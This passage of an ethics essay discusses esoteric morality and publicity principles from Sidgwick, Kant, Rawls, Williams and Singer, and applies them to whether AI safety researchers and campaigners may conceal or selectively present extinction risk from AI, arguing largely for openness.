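It follows that a person may privately recommend what she shouldn't advocate openly, and teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. Philosophers call this esoteric morality. *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, a class handout from Pomona College, presents the argument with a modern example from Peter Singer. If people give up on morality when they hear how much they ought to give to the poor, a campaigner should publicly ask them for less.

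Sidgwick was writing about moral rules rather than dangers, but a researcher who warns ministers about extinction and thinks voters would react badly reasons the same way. Sidgwick also noted that people commonly thought it wrong to voice disturbing religious or political opinions in public speeches, but legitimate for an author to publish them in a book.

Henry Sidgwick knew that most people reject the idea that secrecy can make a bad action good. He thought they should keep rejecting it, because social disapproval can't restrain what nobody sees and concealment weakens a person's habit of telling the truth. He concluded that esoteric morality, the doctrine that some moral views should be shared only with a few, should itself be kept from the public. He nevertheless published this conclusion in *The Methods of Ethics* (p. 490).

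Sidgwick also thought that genuine cases were rare, and he compared lying with celibacy. Society can safely let anyone remain celibate, because people would still want to marry even if they thought celibacy was acceptable. But the aversion to lying depends on the belief that lying is wrong, so it would fade if everyone agreed that people may lie whenever they like. He also observed that professions that relax a moral rule for their own members have usually done so "for the convenience of individuals" and not for the good of the community. A researcher who hates being on television might likewise be serving her own convenience if she decides that television is dangerous.

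### Williams and the colonial governors

Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called this way of thinking "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. The fullest reply comes from de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013), in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish translation of their paper *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They picture white administrators in cane chairs, discussing how best to govern people whom they never consult. The objection, as they present it, runs roughly as follows:

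1. People who act on a secret policy can't ask those it affects what they think of it.
2. Without that criticism, they easily mistake their own interests for everyone's good.
3. A secret policy is therefore likely to go wrong, even if its makers mean well.

Williams's deeper reason was his view that ethics should help people build "a world that will be our world", and that anyone reflecting on a moral question should look for as much shared understanding as possible. Even wise and kind administrators have stopped looking for it if they hide their reasons.

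Parts of the AI safety community resemble Government House, because a small group of highly educated people, some of whom work for the laboratories, have discussed among themselves what the public can cope with. But campaigners who keep quiet lack the governors' power to impose their decisions on others. The comparison fits much better when ministers or company heads join the conversation.

### Kant and Rawls on publicity

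Immanuel Kant thought that a need for secrecy could reveal an injustice. In *Appendix 2* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule the person is acting on, is "inconsistent with publicity". The reasoning is:

1. If I can't reveal my maxim without defeating my purpose, that is because other people would oppose it.
2. If everyone would oppose it, they would do so because it threatens them with injustice.
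3. A maxim that affects other people's rights and works only in secret is therefore unjust.

People sometimes oppose a policy out of selfishness or error, so the second premise is open to doubt. Kant's condition is also less strict than it looks, because it applies to the rule and not to every fact kept secret under it. Everyone knows that ballots are secret, an army can announce that it hides its plans, and a software company can say that it won't describe a security flaw until it has fixed it. But a campaigner can't tell her supporters, "I talk about jobs because you'd leave if you knew what I wanted," and expect them to stay.

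Being able to announce a policy doesn't make it right. Kant pointed out that a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his maxims. A laboratory that publicly announced its intention to gamble with everyone's lives would still have to justify the gamble.

John Rawls reached a similar condition from the idea of an agreement. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what place each of them would have in it. Nobody can agree to terms she hasn't seen, so they must assume that everyone will know the principles. They therefore can't choose any that work only while most people are ignorant of them. Hooker (2010) similarly argues in *Publicity in morality* that moral rules must be suitable for being "widely known and explicitly recognized", for teaching to children, and for justifying one's behaviour to others.

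Rawls's condition concerns principles, and people might well agree in advance that officials may keep a pathogen's genetic sequence secret. They seem much less likely to agree that experts may conceal a threat to everyone's life whenever the experts think it best, because none of them would know whether they were going to be an expert.

### A modern defence of secrecy

De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that anyone who judges actions purely by their results has to accept that some actions are right only if they are kept secret. In one of their examples, a soldier with two small children deserts, and only the general and one or two trustworthy people know about it. If the general quietly gives the man duties behind the lines, the children keep their father and nobody is worse off. But the army would fight less well if it learned that fathers could desert without punishment, so for the general's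 mercy to be right by this standard, he has to keep it secret.

They accuse Rawls of ruling out this case by definition. They argue that whether the general may show mercy in secret is a real moral question, which defining morality as a public system doesn't answer. Williams had also complained that if utilitarianism required that nobody think like a utilitarian, nothing would be left of it. They reply, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, that a theory can be true even if believing it does harm. Likewise, the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone may be true even if publicising it is dangerous.

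Their answer to Hooker matters most for AI. Hooker allows people to break moral rules to prevent a disaster. In reply, they imagine a clever soldier in an army where the others can follow only simple orders, such as never leaving a post. He correctly sees that his position is hopeless and escapes, and then a television crew asks him why he ran. If he explains, other soldiers may abandon positions they could have held, so preventing a disaster may require him to lie. Extinction would be the worst disaster, so people who accept Hooker's exception can't reject all concealment about AI on principle and have to argue instead that it wouldn't help.

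De Lazari-Radek and Singer also require anyone who keeps a secret for the general good to be willing to let others do the same in relevantly similar circumstances. A researcher might hide the risk of extinction because she is convinced that this will save the world, while the head of a laboratory hides it because he is equally convinced that his company must build superintelligence first. She can argue that their circumstances aren't relevantly similar because he is mistaken, but he would say the same about her. The public can't judge between them because it doesn't know that either is hiding the risk.

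In practice the two philosophers recommend openness in most cases. Societies depend on trust, elites are good at justifying their own privileges, and people can't learn to think critically about a policy if its makers deceive them about why they made it. Most people also strongly prefer politicians and doctors to be honest. The philosophers even tell readers who dislike esoteric morality that this is the right reaction, because the public ought to condemn it.

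People who defend useful secrets in public give others a reason to doubt their candor. The blog post *Singer and the Noble Lie* notes that Singer came to promote giving roughly 10% of income to charity after arguing for far more, and never explained the change. The blogger already suspected him of hiding his real view, and took the paper on secrecy as strong confirmation. Singer may have had other reasons for the change, but a reader who knows that he approves of some concealment can't easily rule out that he was hiding his view.

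### Silence, emphasis and lies

In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok defined secrecy as intentional concealment. She argued that all deception involves keeping something secret, but that people can keep a secret without deceiving anyone. She therefore presumed that lying is wrong unless it can be justified, but did not presume the same about secrecy in general. She was much more suspicious of secrecy by people with power over others, because those they affect can't hold them to account.

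Selective emphasis lies between silence and deception. Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, describes how adults simplify facts for young children and choose what the children see and hear. We justify this by saying that children are still developing, but that doesn't justify treating voters the same way. Some selection is unavoidable, since nobody can say everything. Selection becomes deception when a speaker picks true statements to make the listener believe something false. De Lazari-Radek and Singer repeat an example that Bok found in a Catholic textbook of medical ethics. A feverish patient asks for his temperature, and the doctor says that it is normal today, adding silently that it is normal for someone in his condition.

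A researcher who declines a television interview withholds her own explanation without misleading viewers or preventing another expert from taking her place. She can also say openly that she thinks short interviews distort the argument. Her silence would be harder to defend if she worked at a laboratory and knew of a specific danger that nobody outside it had heard about. Persuading every other expert to refuse would also be harder to defend, because she would then control what viewers could learn from anyone.

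A campaigner who speaks only of jobs while aiming for a halt to superintelligence is using selective emphasis, but whether she is also deceiving people depends largely on what she asks them to support. People who sign a petition for a halt know what they are supporting, even if they don't know her main reason for it. If the petition calls for retraining workers and she later presents the signatures as support for a halt, she has used their names for something they never agreed to. When a journalist asks what else she wants, she has to answer honestly, refuse or lie. She can avoid this difficulty by stating her larger aim from the start, as some people who put nearer harms first already do.

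An expert who tells ministers of a grave risk and tells voters there is none is lying. Voters choose a government partly by how it handles danger, and his lie makes it impossible for them to judge that. Officials may be tempted to deny a risk when they want to calm people. In March 2009, after months of small earthquakes around the Italian city of L'Aquila, a technician's warning of a large one alarmed people nearby, but no large earthquake came. A senior civil protection official then said on television that, according to scientists, there was no danger. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people, some of whom, relatives said, had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. Courts eventually cleared six experts but upheld the official's conviction for manslaughter. Nobody showed that the official knew a disaster was coming, so an expert who denies a risk he knows about behaves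 worse.

Someone who cares only about results could still defend the expert's lie if it did enough good. Suppose it is worth 10 points if nobody finds out and costs 100 if somebody does. It then pays only if the chance of exposure, p, is below about 9%:

10 × (1 − p) = 100 × p, so p = 10 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.09

With a 5% chance of exposure each year, the chance of exposure within two years is 9.75%, so a lie that has to last two years isn't worth telling. But if the lie would prevent extinction, and we score that at 10,000 points instead of 10, it is worth telling unless the chance of exposure is above 99%. Practical objections to lying are therefore least persuasive to people who believe the stakes are highest. These people need strong evidence that the lie would prevent the disaster, and no one has shown that concealment reduces the risk from AI.

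### Whether people have a claim to know

The democratic argument against limiting public communication about AI risk doesn't depend on whether secrecy works:

1. People have a claim to help decide whether others may expose them to a grave risk.
2. They can't act on that claim unless they know about the risk.
3. Those who know about it therefore shouldn't keep it from them.

Experts can estimate how likely a catastrophe is but have no special authority on how much risk is worth taking. A patient with a disease that AI might cure could reasonably accept more danger than a healthy parent of small children. Cholbi (2020), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, makes a related argument about moral theories. Each person knows benefits and burdens largely from her own point of view, so a theory she ought not to believe can't justify to her the burdens it places on her.

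The argument doesn't establish who has a duty to inform the public. In 1986, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US Congress passed a law requiring American companies to tell local communities about the hazardous chemicals they keep. The law puts this duty on the companies, not on every chemist who understands the danger. By analogy, a laboratory that believes its systems could cause extinction owes the public an explanation, and so does a government that lets the work continue. An independent researcher who learned about the danger from books has a weaker duty, mainly not to mislead anyone.

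A right to know might mean that nobody may stop people from finding out about a danger, and the books and websites on superintelligence already satisfy that. It might also require somebody to tell them, since a voter who has never heard of the danger won't look for a book about it.

The main reply is that people have no right to have every speculative danger publicised. Hearing about 1,000 unlikely catastrophes for one minute each would take nearly 17 hours a day. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating in 2008, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, published an assessment concluding that the collisions were safe, because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic ones for billions of years. Anyone could read and criticise the assessment, and it would be odd to say that physicists should also have warned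 every household.

False alarms do harm too. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine probably gave several hundred of them a paralysing illness. A false alarm about superintelligence could delay new medicines if it led to a halt in AI development. It could also harm individuals, such as a student who drops out because she expects the world to end.

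These are good reasons to report the danger accurately, including how much experts disagree about it, but weak reasons for silence. CERN could reassure people by pointing to billions of years of natural collisions, but AI researchers have nothing comparable. The danger is also no longer an obscure theory, now that the heads of the companies building the technology have signed a warning about it. And both a false alarm and a missed warning would harm the public, which gives it a claim to weigh one against the other.

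### When a limit might be justified

Even people who accept the democratic argument can allow some limits. Four conditions would make a limit easier to defend:

- It prevents a specific harm. "This text would let someone disable a model's safeguards" is specific, whereas "people might panic" is not.
- It lasts for a limited time, so that people eventually learn what others withheld and can judge the decision.
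- Outsiders review it and can overrule it, as a check on people who mistake their own convenience for the public good.
- Those who impose it could announce the policy without defeating its purpose.

The four forms of limit meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Limit on | Specific harm | Limited time | Outside review | Could be announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Yes for a technical flaw, doubtful for the argument about superintelligence | Yes for a flaw, until someone fixes it | Possible, if reviewers keep the secret | Yes for a flaw, awkward for "ministers but not voters" |
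| Channel | Distortion, which is hard to predict | Usually not | Yes, since anyone can read the long version | Yes |
| Timing | Depends on the reason for waiting | Only with a date or a clear trigger | Possible | Usually |
| Content | Misunderstanding or boredom | Usually not | Only if a full version is public | Yes for a summary, no for a hidden aim |

Limits on which channels carry an idea are the easiest to justify because people can still read the long version, although these limits often have no end date. The Centre for Effective Altruism could publish its caution about the mass media without defeating its purpose.

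A delay in informing the public is reasonable if it ends on a known date or when a company has repaired a flaw. Waiting until the movement has enough allies is harder to defend, since nobody outside the movement can tell when that will be. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, the public could still be uninformed when it does.

It makes sense to restrict who hears about a method of misusing an AI system, because the harm is clear and a few qualified outsiders can check the decision to restrict it. There is little reason to restrict the general argument about AI risk, which is already public. Telling only ministers about the risk also leaves out the people those ministers answer to.

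Whether it is acceptable to limit the content of a message depends mostly on whether a curious listener can find the rest. MIRI reduces its case to a book title but publishes its reasons at length, so anyone who doubts the title can examine them. The campaigner who talks about jobs could do the same by putting her views on extinction on her website. If she won't because she expects her supporters to leave over them, she is relying on support they would withdraw if they knew.
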